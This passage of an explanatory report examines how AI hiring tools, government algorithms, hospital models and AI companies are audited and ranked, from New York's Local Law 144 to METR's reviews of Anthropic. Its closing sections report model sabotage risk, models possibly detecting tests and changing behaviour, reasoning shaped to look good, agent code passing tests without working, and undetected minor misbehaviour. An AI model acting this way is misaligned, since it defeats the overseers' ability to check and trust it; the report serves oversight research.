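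The notice must state which characteristics the tool assesses and that candidates can request an alternative selection process, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that employers can refuse the request unless another law, such as a disability law, requires them to grant it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

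The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers could therefore buy the same software, and only the one that treats the score as the most important factor would have to publish an audit. The other could publish nothing by maintaining that the score counts no more than the interview, a claim candidates cannot check.

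### What 391 employers published

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits and notices. Wright and colleagues had chosen the employers at random from a list of mostly companies that hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

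| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| **All** | **391** | **18 (5%)** | **13 (3%)** |

Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, counts 14 audits and 12 notices because it includes only employers with open jobs in the city. These employers are the better group for judging the notices, since a notice usually accompanies a job advertisement.

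These low figures do not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an outsider who finds no disclosure cannot tell whether the employer had to make one. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations, which have different legal consequences and would take different evidence to confirm.

| Possible explanation | Has the employer broken the law? | Evidence that would help |
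|---|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No | An inspection of its hiring software |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool | An inspection of the tool and how recruiters use it |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if that decision is wrong | Records of how much weight recruiters give the score |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool | The date of first use |
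| It has an audit but chose not to publish it | Yes, if the law covers the tool | The unpublished audit |
| It sends notices directly to applicants | Not as far as the notice is concerned | A copy of the notice |
| It published the documents somewhere obscure | Perhaps, since the audit summary must be easy to find | A longer search |

The compliance rate is the share of covered employers that published an audit, but nobody outside the companies knows how many employers are covered. The 14 published audits would mean about 10% compliance if the law covered half of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, and 100% if it covered only the 14 that published. The number of covered employers that published is also uncertain, because some of the 14 may have published without having to. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was outside the law.

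Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. The law seems to have changed that company's behaviour, but anyone searching its website would be unable to tell the change from evasion.

Finding the documents was also hard. Students often gave up after visiting an average of 17 to 19 pages, and fewer than a third of the documents they took for bias audits actually were. The number of audits found depends on how thoroughly people search. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that a legal publication had found only five companies' results in the law's first months, while Wright and colleagues found 14 employers' reports within a month after it took effect.

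The study probably misses some notices because the students never applied for a job, and employers may send notices only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs. Neither limitation affects the main finding that an outsider cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance under a law that lets each employer decide whether it is covered.

### What the published audits contain

Almost all the results that Wright and colleagues found were favourable, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish them. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

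Employers have a financial reason not to publish low ratios. A year of fines at the highest daily rate is $547,500 for one violation, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a private litigant bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios before their study began. The employer did not reply when they asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool.

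Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined the contents more closely. They collected every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors also replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the old report would be lost unless someone had saved a copy.

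They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding of nine low ratios out of 386, which counts ratios rather than audits. Those 386 ratios came from 13 separate reports, so the nine low ones could have been spread over as many as nine reports. The later sample is also larger. Quoting either figure without its unit could make the same kind of evidence look reassuring or alarming.

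Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, consider the audits incomplete for reasons that would apply even if every ratio were above 0.8.

An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may post an audit based on few or none of its own applicants. An auditor who lacks enough real data can use test data instead, as happened in about 16% of the reports. Two audits could not show how the tool treats real applicants, because one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function and the other used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

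The required measure may also miss disparities in whom the employer selects. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often set a different cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 14 are men and six are women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

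Finally, applicants' race or sex is often unknown. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for more people than it was available for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing applicants could make. For any group:

Lowest possible selection rate = *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Highest possible selection rate = (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

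Here *n* is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, *s* is how many of them the tool selected, and *x* is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.80. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If it selected all 20 women instead, their rate would be 60 ÷ 120, or 50%, and the ratio would be 1.

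With this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show how many ratios could have been below 0.8, not how many tools are estimated to discriminate.

Auditors also made basic errors. The ratio compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. In 86% of the audits, the date the employer first used the tool was missing, though the law requires it. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants.

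Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits in a standard format and want employers to register an audit before using a tool. They also recommend that each report name the people who reviewed the results and explain how the employer decides what to change. Current reports contain figures about a tool but are not required to show that anyone at the company acted on them.

### Auditing the enforcer

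The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the audit called the enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested whether a complaint would reach it. They called 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The calls worked like seeded cases because the auditors knew where each one should have gone. DLA Piper gives the percentage but not the number of calls, so the figure may come from a small sample. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking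 the law.

The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

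The comparison is strong evidence about the department because both sides examined the same material. The 17 violations are only potential, and one company could account for several, so the count does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

The 32 companies also came from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers with published audits. The department therefore checked only companies that had at least tried to comply, and could not have found an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing. The Comptroller's staff went a little further by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that the law might cover.

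In its response, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is a poor defence, since the department had few ways of obtaining such evidence. Most of the test calls were misdirected, the website gave unclear instructions, and job seekers rarely know whether software has scored them or whether the law covers it. Complaints would therefore probably be few even if many employers were breaking the law.

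The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to investigate why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises because better complaint handling will not reveal employers nobody complains about.

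The department cited limited resources. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law does allow such investigations. If so, the department is choosing to be passive, and the city council could hold it to account for that choice.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under this law and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings, although DLA Piper also sells compliance advice.

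The Comptroller's audit examined the department that checks employers, and the employers hire auditors to check their tools. None of these parties had to find out whether a candidate had missed out on a job because a tool was biased. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since required a study of a related question, how algorithmic tools affect employees.

### New York's audits of its city agencies

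The same Comptroller had already examined how New York City governs its own use of AI. The first audit, published in 2023, covered January 2019 to November 2022 and a sample of agencies, including the police, the schools, child welfare and the buildings department. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches", according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

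An agency can use AI indirectly without having to account for it, as the buildings department did. Officials told the auditors that they had no AI policies because the department did not use AI. But the Forum reported that the department let façade inspectors for tall buildings use AI tools to look for defects, in addition to any required hands-on inspection. The department did not ask the inspectors to report whether they used these tools. An inventory based on the department's answers would have listed no AI, much as an employer's silence under Local Law 144 might suggest that it has no automated tools.

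The Comptroller's staff published a follow-up in August 2026. As of April that year, the city had only partly implemented each of the three 2023 recommendations. It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to develop a process for assessing risks. But it still had no complete inventory of AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Risk assessments were consultative or voluntary, and agencies decided for themselves which tools to report.

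Smart Cities Dive lists other unfinished work, including requirements for approving AI tools and procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. So more than three years after the first audit, the city had made more progress on definitions and committees than on controls that could stop a faulty system.

The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more honestly, using more tools, or both. Without an independent check of what agencies leave out, the total has the same weakness as a count of reported incidents.

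### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) set out a framework for auditing government algorithms. Its *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied the framework to nine systems in use. Most were simple, such as decision trees that apply legal rules, and only two were technically complex.

The Court's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), describes five perspectives. Governance and accountability covers written responsibilities, risk assessment, agreements with suppliers and monitoring. The model and data perspective includes checks for bias. Privacy covers impact assessments and whether an organisation collects more data than it needs. IT management covers who can open or change a system and whether there are backups. The fifth perspective, ethics, applies across the other four.

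An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important element. Three of the nine passed.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed | – |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to addresses | Passed | – |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends councils signals for checking welfare payments | Passed | – |
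| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses the risk of applications for pandemic support | Failed | IT controls |
| Benefits department | Helps decide housing benefit claims | Failed | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps decide state pension claims | Failed | IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed | No bias checks or privacy assessment |
| Migration department | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | No clear division of duties with the supplier |
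| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | Could not verify the supplier's system |

The verdicts alone do not show what was wrong with each algorithm. The pension algorithm failed mainly because the organisation could not show that only the right staff had access, so the verdict does not establish whether the algorithm calculated pensions correctly. The police system had shortcomings on several elements but got the same overall result. The Court deliberately chose algorithms with a large effect on the public and a high risk of misuse. It warns that the results do not support general conclusions about the Dutch government, so they do not show that two-thirds of government algorithms fail.

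The Court established why one agency lacked control over its supplier's system, which the Barcelona audit had not done. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced its photo checker under an agreement with no clear terms about the algorithm, so it could not check whether the system still worked as intended. By contrast, the agency that sends traffic fines had a written service-quality agreement with the vehicle authority that supplies its data, and regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions.

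The audit was less informative about harm, because the Court identified missing checks but did not determine what their results would have been. Most organisations did not check for bias, so the Court could not rule out that some algorithms treated certain groups unfairly. Some organisations took the absence of error messages as proof that a system worked. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so it was unclear whether it was approving and rejecting the right applications.

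The audit's selection rules also excluded systems that were no longer in use. One was a risk model for benefit claims. Officials had shut it down in July 2020, and the data protection authority had found its use of nationality discriminatory. Limiting the audit to current systems makes it easier to fix what the auditors find, but it leaves out some of the systems most likely to have harmed people.

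The minister responsible for digital government promised to work with the audited organisations on the shortcomings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. The Court could publish that criticism and send it to parliament, but it left the responsible minister to make the two organisations act.

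Two years later the Court looked at government AI more broadly. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the Court counted 433 systems that the government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the official register of algorithms. Unlike in New York, auditors could count the missing entries because they had asked the government directly.

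### Australia's tax office

The Australian National Audit Office published an audit in February 2025 of how the country's tax office governs AI. The tax office had 43 models of its own in use in May 2024, and the auditors judged its arrangements for governing AI "partly effective".

The clearest failure was that 74% of the models in use had no completed assessment, although the tax office's data ethics framework required one for each model. The auditors also found no evidence that anyone was continuously monitoring the performance of the 14 models that the tax office had introduced between July 2023 and May 2024.

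The tax office accepted all seven recommendations and planned to have a monitoring system for its models by December 2026. Acceptance only commits the office to act, so the auditors would have to return to find out whether the monitoring works.

Australia's Auditor-General explains in the foreword that the office will concentrate on governance while it develops the ability to test AI tools more deeply. The missing ethics assessments therefore do not show whether the tax models were fair, and completed ones would not have either.

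### What public auditors can add

Public auditors can often establish facts that outside researchers can only guess at. Wright and colleagues had to work from public websites, while the Comptroller's staff could establish that the department had not used its enforcement workbook. Auditors can also follow up years later, as the Comptroller did in New York, and they publish findings that an organisation might prefer to keep private.

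The main disadvantage of public audits is that they are slow. The Comptroller's first audit of city agencies covered the period through November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it could provide little information about the chatbots that staff soon began to use. The audit of Local Law 144 appeared two and a half years after enforcement began. An agency can replace a system, or apply it to thousands of people, before auditors finish their report.

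Official audits can measure how well a system performs if auditors choose to test this. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* found that the city website's chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. In the Netherlands, the justice inspectorate examined OxRec, an algorithm that probation services use about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports the inspectorate's finding that the algorithm had never predicted reoffending accurately. A document review might have confirmed that the probation services had a procedure for using the score without revealing that the score was unreliable.

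Auditors can investigate what happened to the people affected by a score, which its accuracy alone does not establish, and they don't need specialist knowledge of AI to do so. At the benefits agency, they could draw a random sample of withheld payments and have experienced caseworkers decide those claims again without seeing the score. They could then estimate how many honest claimants had lost money, and check the payment records to see how many had got it back.

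## Surveys, interviews and rankings

Public auditors usually examine a few organisations at a time. Researchers can cover more by putting the same survey questions to thousands, interviewing staff or scoring published documents. But these methods rely on what people say about their own work or what their organisations have published.

### What US hospitals say they check

Many US hospitals have electronic health records with built-in models that predict, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. A model that works well on the developer's data may work less well on a particular hospital's patients, so the hospital needs to check it on its own data.

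Nong and colleagues used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to find out how many hospitals evaluate the predictive models they use, and published the results in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. Of the 2,425 hospitals in the analysis, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked their models for accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias.

Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to report checking their models. Hospitals that used models for billing were less likely to report checks than those that used them to predict inpatients' risks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly regard administrative uses as low-risk.

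The 44% figure depends on how one counts, because the survey asked each hospital what share of its models it had evaluated, with answers from "all" to "none". *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers in more detail for the US government.

| Check on local data | Year | All or most models | Some or few models | Any models |
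|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2023 | 63% | 17% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 2024 | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Bias | 2023 | 44% | 29% | 73% |
| Bias | 2024 | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 2024 | 58% | 20% | 79% |

So "fewer than half of hospitals check for bias" and "nearly three-quarters check for bias" could both describe the 2023 answers. In 2024 another 21% did not know whether their hospital had checked for bias, which leaves about 5% who said it had checked none of its models. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person does not know, the hospital would probably struggle to answer a regulator's questions.

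The 2024 survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating models. Two-thirds of hospitals named a committee for predictive AI, and 74% named more than one person or group. This could mean that several people check each model, or that each expects another to do it. The question did not cover to whom these people were accountable, which is half of the relationship that Bovens describes.

### How far to trust the answers

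Chief information officers have a reason to describe their own department favourably. They can also do so without lying, because the survey does not say how thorough an evaluation has to be. Suppose every hospital that has checked its models says so, and some of the others say so too. Then:

Reported share = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *g*

Here *t* is the true share of hospitals that have checked their models, and *g* is the share of the remaining hospitals that wrongly report a check. The reported share checking for bias would have risen from 44% in 2023 to 57% a year later, with no change in actual checking, if the 2023 answers were accurate and 23% of the hospitals without such checks had begun to claim them. Growing public concern about biased models could encourage both real checks and false claims.

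Some of the answers look suspiciously uniform. In 2023, 85% of for-profit hospitals reported checking all or most models for accuracy, and the same share reported checking them for bias. At non-profit hospitals, the figures were 60% and 38%. For-profit hospitals may be more thorough, or a few large chains may have given the same answer for every hospital and every kind of check. An evaluator could find out by requesting evaluation reports from a random sample of the hospitals that answered "all" or "most".

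Another problem is that only 58% of hospitals responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and other characteristics, but weighting does not help if, among similar hospitals, those with something good to report are more willing to respond.

Even so, the survey found a pattern that auditors visiting a handful of hospitals would have missed. Between 2023 and 2024, the share checking all or most models for bias rose from 46% to 62% among hospitals in larger systems but only from 30% to 31% among independent ones. Exaggerated answers could explain this only if exaggeration had grown much more in the larger systems. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, quotes Nong's concern that rural and poorer hospitals buy products designed for patients very different from their own.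 A regulator with few inspectors could use such results to decide which hospitals to inspect.

### How developers oversee software agents

Interviews can uncover practices that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who regularly use agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks on their own.

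The developers described overseeing the agent in four ways: configuring it before giving it a task, planning the work with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent has written any code to reject, so an evaluator who looked only at how often developers rejected code would miss much of their oversight.

The interviews also showed that developers found it difficult to review code that an agent had written, and that some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky because agents' code can pass its tests and still not work, according to research that Dhanorkar and colleagues cite. The company's records would show that the code had passed and a developer had approved it, but not that the developer had relied on the tests instead of reading the code.

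Seventeen interviews can show that a shortcut exists but not how common it is. The researchers and 12 of the developers work at Microsoft, and the researchers recruited participants through contacts and referrals. Developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have greater difficulties, which is plausible, but they deliberately interviewed heavy users.

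### When keeping records changes the work

Evaluators often use an organisation's records to check what its staff say, but the need to keep records can change what staff do. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the way organisations reshape their work so that they can document it for accountability. To record an activity, an organisation has to divide it into units that a computer can track and get staff to work in those units. At the benefits agency, for example, a new rule might require caseworkers to fill in a form whenever they override the ranking. Caseworkers with long queues might then override it less often, which would weaken oversight even though the agency kept better records.

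Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They recruited the respondents through Prolific, an online platform that pays participants, from 400 professionals in 21 countries who had experience in software development.

Of the 100, 87 said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed the organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details. But 23 said staff had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people who made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

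That last account is a single, unverified anonymous report. It still matters to an auditor, because someone who examined the records only on the day of the audit would see nothing wrong. Comparing those records with backups from the weeks before and after might expose the changes.

The percentages are less useful, because paid volunteers from one platform do not represent organisations in general, and most had no more than five years' experience. But reports of evasion are probably more credible than reports of improvement, because respondents gain little by inventing failures at their own workplace. Anonymous respondents can also more easily mention problems they would hide from an inspector.

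### Which audits had consequences

Researchers can also collect documents and classify them, as Rismani and colleagues did with 791 measures of AI systems. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) did the same for audits, to find out which ones lead to consequences. It defined an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. "Independent" here means separate from the team that built the system, so another department of the same company can qualify.

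They found 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 by reading the proceedings of some conferences and searching others by keyword. These include papers on auditing methods as well as audits of particular products, models or datasets. They also gathered examples of audits by journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultants.

Only some of the audits led to consequences, such as a product recall, a redesign, a change in company policy or a ban. Birhane and colleagues call such impact "fairly uncommon" and link it to an audit's design, methods and institutional context. Part of that context is the auditor's relationship with the audited organisation, which often chooses and pays the auditors it contracts. Auditors without a contract can pursue the public's concerns, but they struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the company.

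The review can show which features tend to accompany consequences, but not that they cause them. A journalist may choose a system that is already controversial, and a regulator might have acted on it without the audit. The researchers picked the examples from outside universities to illustrate each type of auditor, so those examples cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The review may also have missed some consequences, since a company can quietly fix a fault without crediting the audit that found it.

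### Grading AI companies

Rankings combine many judgements into one order. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compares nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public documents, test results and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Seven experts graded each company in each domain, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators, and the published grades are averages.

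The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first with a C+ overall, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both received a C. For governance and accountability, it gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

A company can miss a higher letter grade by a few hundredths of a point. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives overall scores of 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.66 for Anthropic. On the institute's scale a C+ begins at 2.3 and a B− at 2.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts disagreed by much more than these margins.

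Expert judgement can catch things a checklist would miss. The institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but says the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. However, experts can only judge what they know about. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon classifiers in August, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the gap could not have affected the company's B for governance and accountability.

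### Scoring countries' policies

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* ranks 135 countries. In its first edition, researchers mainly recorded whether a country had a policy on a given subject and whether it was binding. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) describe a second edition that also covers how governments could implement their policies. Researchers now ask whether a policy names a responsible body and includes a plan, a budget and arrangements for monitoring.

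These additions have little effect on the score. For each subject, such as human oversight or access to redress, a country can earn up to 22 points for AI policy:

- up to 12 for the type of document and whether it is binding
- up to 1 each for its scope, public consultation, provisions for implementation, and coverage of the subject
- up to 6 for government initiatives, at two points each

A country with a binding law therefore loses at most one point out of 22 if the law names no responsible body and requires no monitoring. The initiatives are better evidence of action, but the index counts them without measuring what they achieved. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not assess whether policies work.

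The index also reduces a country's score by 4% to 10% if there are documented cases of its government using AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring. This penalty has the same weakness as a count of reported incidents, because a government that prevents journalists and campaigners from investigating may avoid it. Adeleke and colleagues accept that evidence may be scarcer in countries with such governments.

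### How weights change the order

Suppose an evaluator scores two agencies from 0 to 100 on their policy documents, on how well staff review decisions in practice, and on redress.

| | Documents | Review in practice | Redress | Score with 60/20/20 weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 90 | 40 | 30 | **68** | 53 |
| Agency B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 56 | **60** |

Agency A ranks higher if documents count for 60% of the total, but Agency B does if all three components count equally. If the other two components share the remaining weight equally, the order changes when documents count for about 43%. An evaluator can also give documents 60% of the score without openly choosing any weights, by using five equally weighted indicators, three of which concern documents.

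The *Global Index on Responsible AI* gives 60% of the weight to government policy, 10% to the work of civil society groups and 30% to broader conditions such as the rule of law. These weights build on an exercise for the first edition in which the index's own team distributed 100 points.

Adeleke and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by recalculating the ranking with other weights and methods. Norway stayed first throughout the range they report. South Africa, ranked 77th, could place anywhere from 48th to 79th, and China, ranked 42nd, anywhere from 40th to 72nd. About a third of countries moved by more than ten places. Publishing these ranges is good practice, but a government promoting its rank can leave them out.

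In an average, a high score in one area can also hide a failure in another. Agency A's excellent documents do not help a claimant who cannot get a wrong decision corrected. The readiness assessment by Legara and colleagues avoids this problem because it has no total score.

### Learning to score well

Organisations that know how they will be scored can raise their scores without improving much else. The Future of Life Institute publishes advice on how companies can raise their grades "with relatively modest effort". It tells Mistral, which came last, to publish a full safety framework and governance structure. Doing so would give outsiders commitments to hold Mistral to, but the company could still ignore them.

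Companies can also abandon commitments after receiving credit for them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier pledges to pause development. Repeated rankings can reveal these changes if the reviewers compare new documents with old ones.

Changing the indicators from time to time makes a ranking harder to game but also makes progress harder to measure. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* changed so much between editions that Adeleke and colleagues do not compare countries' overall scores. They compare only simpler facts that both editions recorded, such as whether a policy exists and whether it is binding.

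## Outside reviews of frontier AI companies

Experts who rank AI companies work mostly from what the companies choose to publish. An outside reviewer can sometimes also read internal records and question staff, but only if the company agrees, and the company usually wants a say over what the reviewer publishes. The most detailed reviews so far have been of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. The non-profit METR has carried out several.

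### Compliance and adequacy

Many frontier companies have a safety framework, a document describing how the company will keep catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted bioweapons or large cyberattacks, at an acceptable level. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) counted 12 companies with a published framework in May 2025. They point out that outsiders, and even many people inside a company, often cannot tell whether the company follows its framework.

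Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of review. In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether a company follows its framework. In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will read every alert about its own AI agents within a week. A compliance reviewer would look for alerts that nobody read in time. An adequacy reviewer would ask how much damage an agent could do in that week, because the company could keep its promise and still be running a serious risk.

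If a company's framework promises only "appropriate monitoring", a reviewer could accept almost anything as compliance. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest translating the framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. They also describe levels of review, from minimalist to comprehensive.

| Question | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A large accounting firm | The accounting firm with subject experts |
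| What do they examine? | Documents such as organisation charts | Also internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems |
| What do they check against? | The framework's own wording | A detailed list of controls |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| What happens if the company has not complied? | No delay to its plans | Certain plans wait until it complies in key areas |
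| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version provides very little accountability. If the reviewer found serious breaches, the company could still truthfully announce that a review had taken place and release its next model on schedule.

The case for compliance reviews rests mainly on evidence from other industries. For example, Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. They found no practical guidance on how to review an AI company's framework, and they warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security. At least one of the 14 authors was affiliated with METR, which the paper names as a possible reviewer.

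### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are closer to adequacy reviews but do not fit either category exactly, because METR responds to the company's case instead of building its own. Anthropic writes a risk report arguing that the danger from its models is low, and METR judges whether the evidence supports that argument.

The series began in October 2025 with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the full report, an internal critique by Anthropic staff and some unpublished test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm each assumption on a list that its assessment depended on.

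One of these questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Reviewers often look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but this reasoning is less trustworthy if the developer has trained the model to make it look good. Anthropic first replied that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An evaluator who read only the finished document would have had no reason to doubt the original answer.

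METR agreed that the risk was low but still disagreed with some of the published reasoning. It thought Anthropic had overstated how well its tests could rule out the possibility that the model recognised it was being tested and changed its behaviour in response. It also thought Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

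Anthropic removed small parts of its report before publication, mostly technical details about training its models. METR considered these redactions reasonable, and only a few affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement but changed nothing. The public can read the assumptions METR asked about, but not Anthropic's answers.

The review depended heavily on trust. METR wanted to check the written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence about a whole company. METR acknowledged at the time that it had to assume good faith on many points and that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

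### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR's next two reviews covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. However, it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught, which suggested that there might be more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

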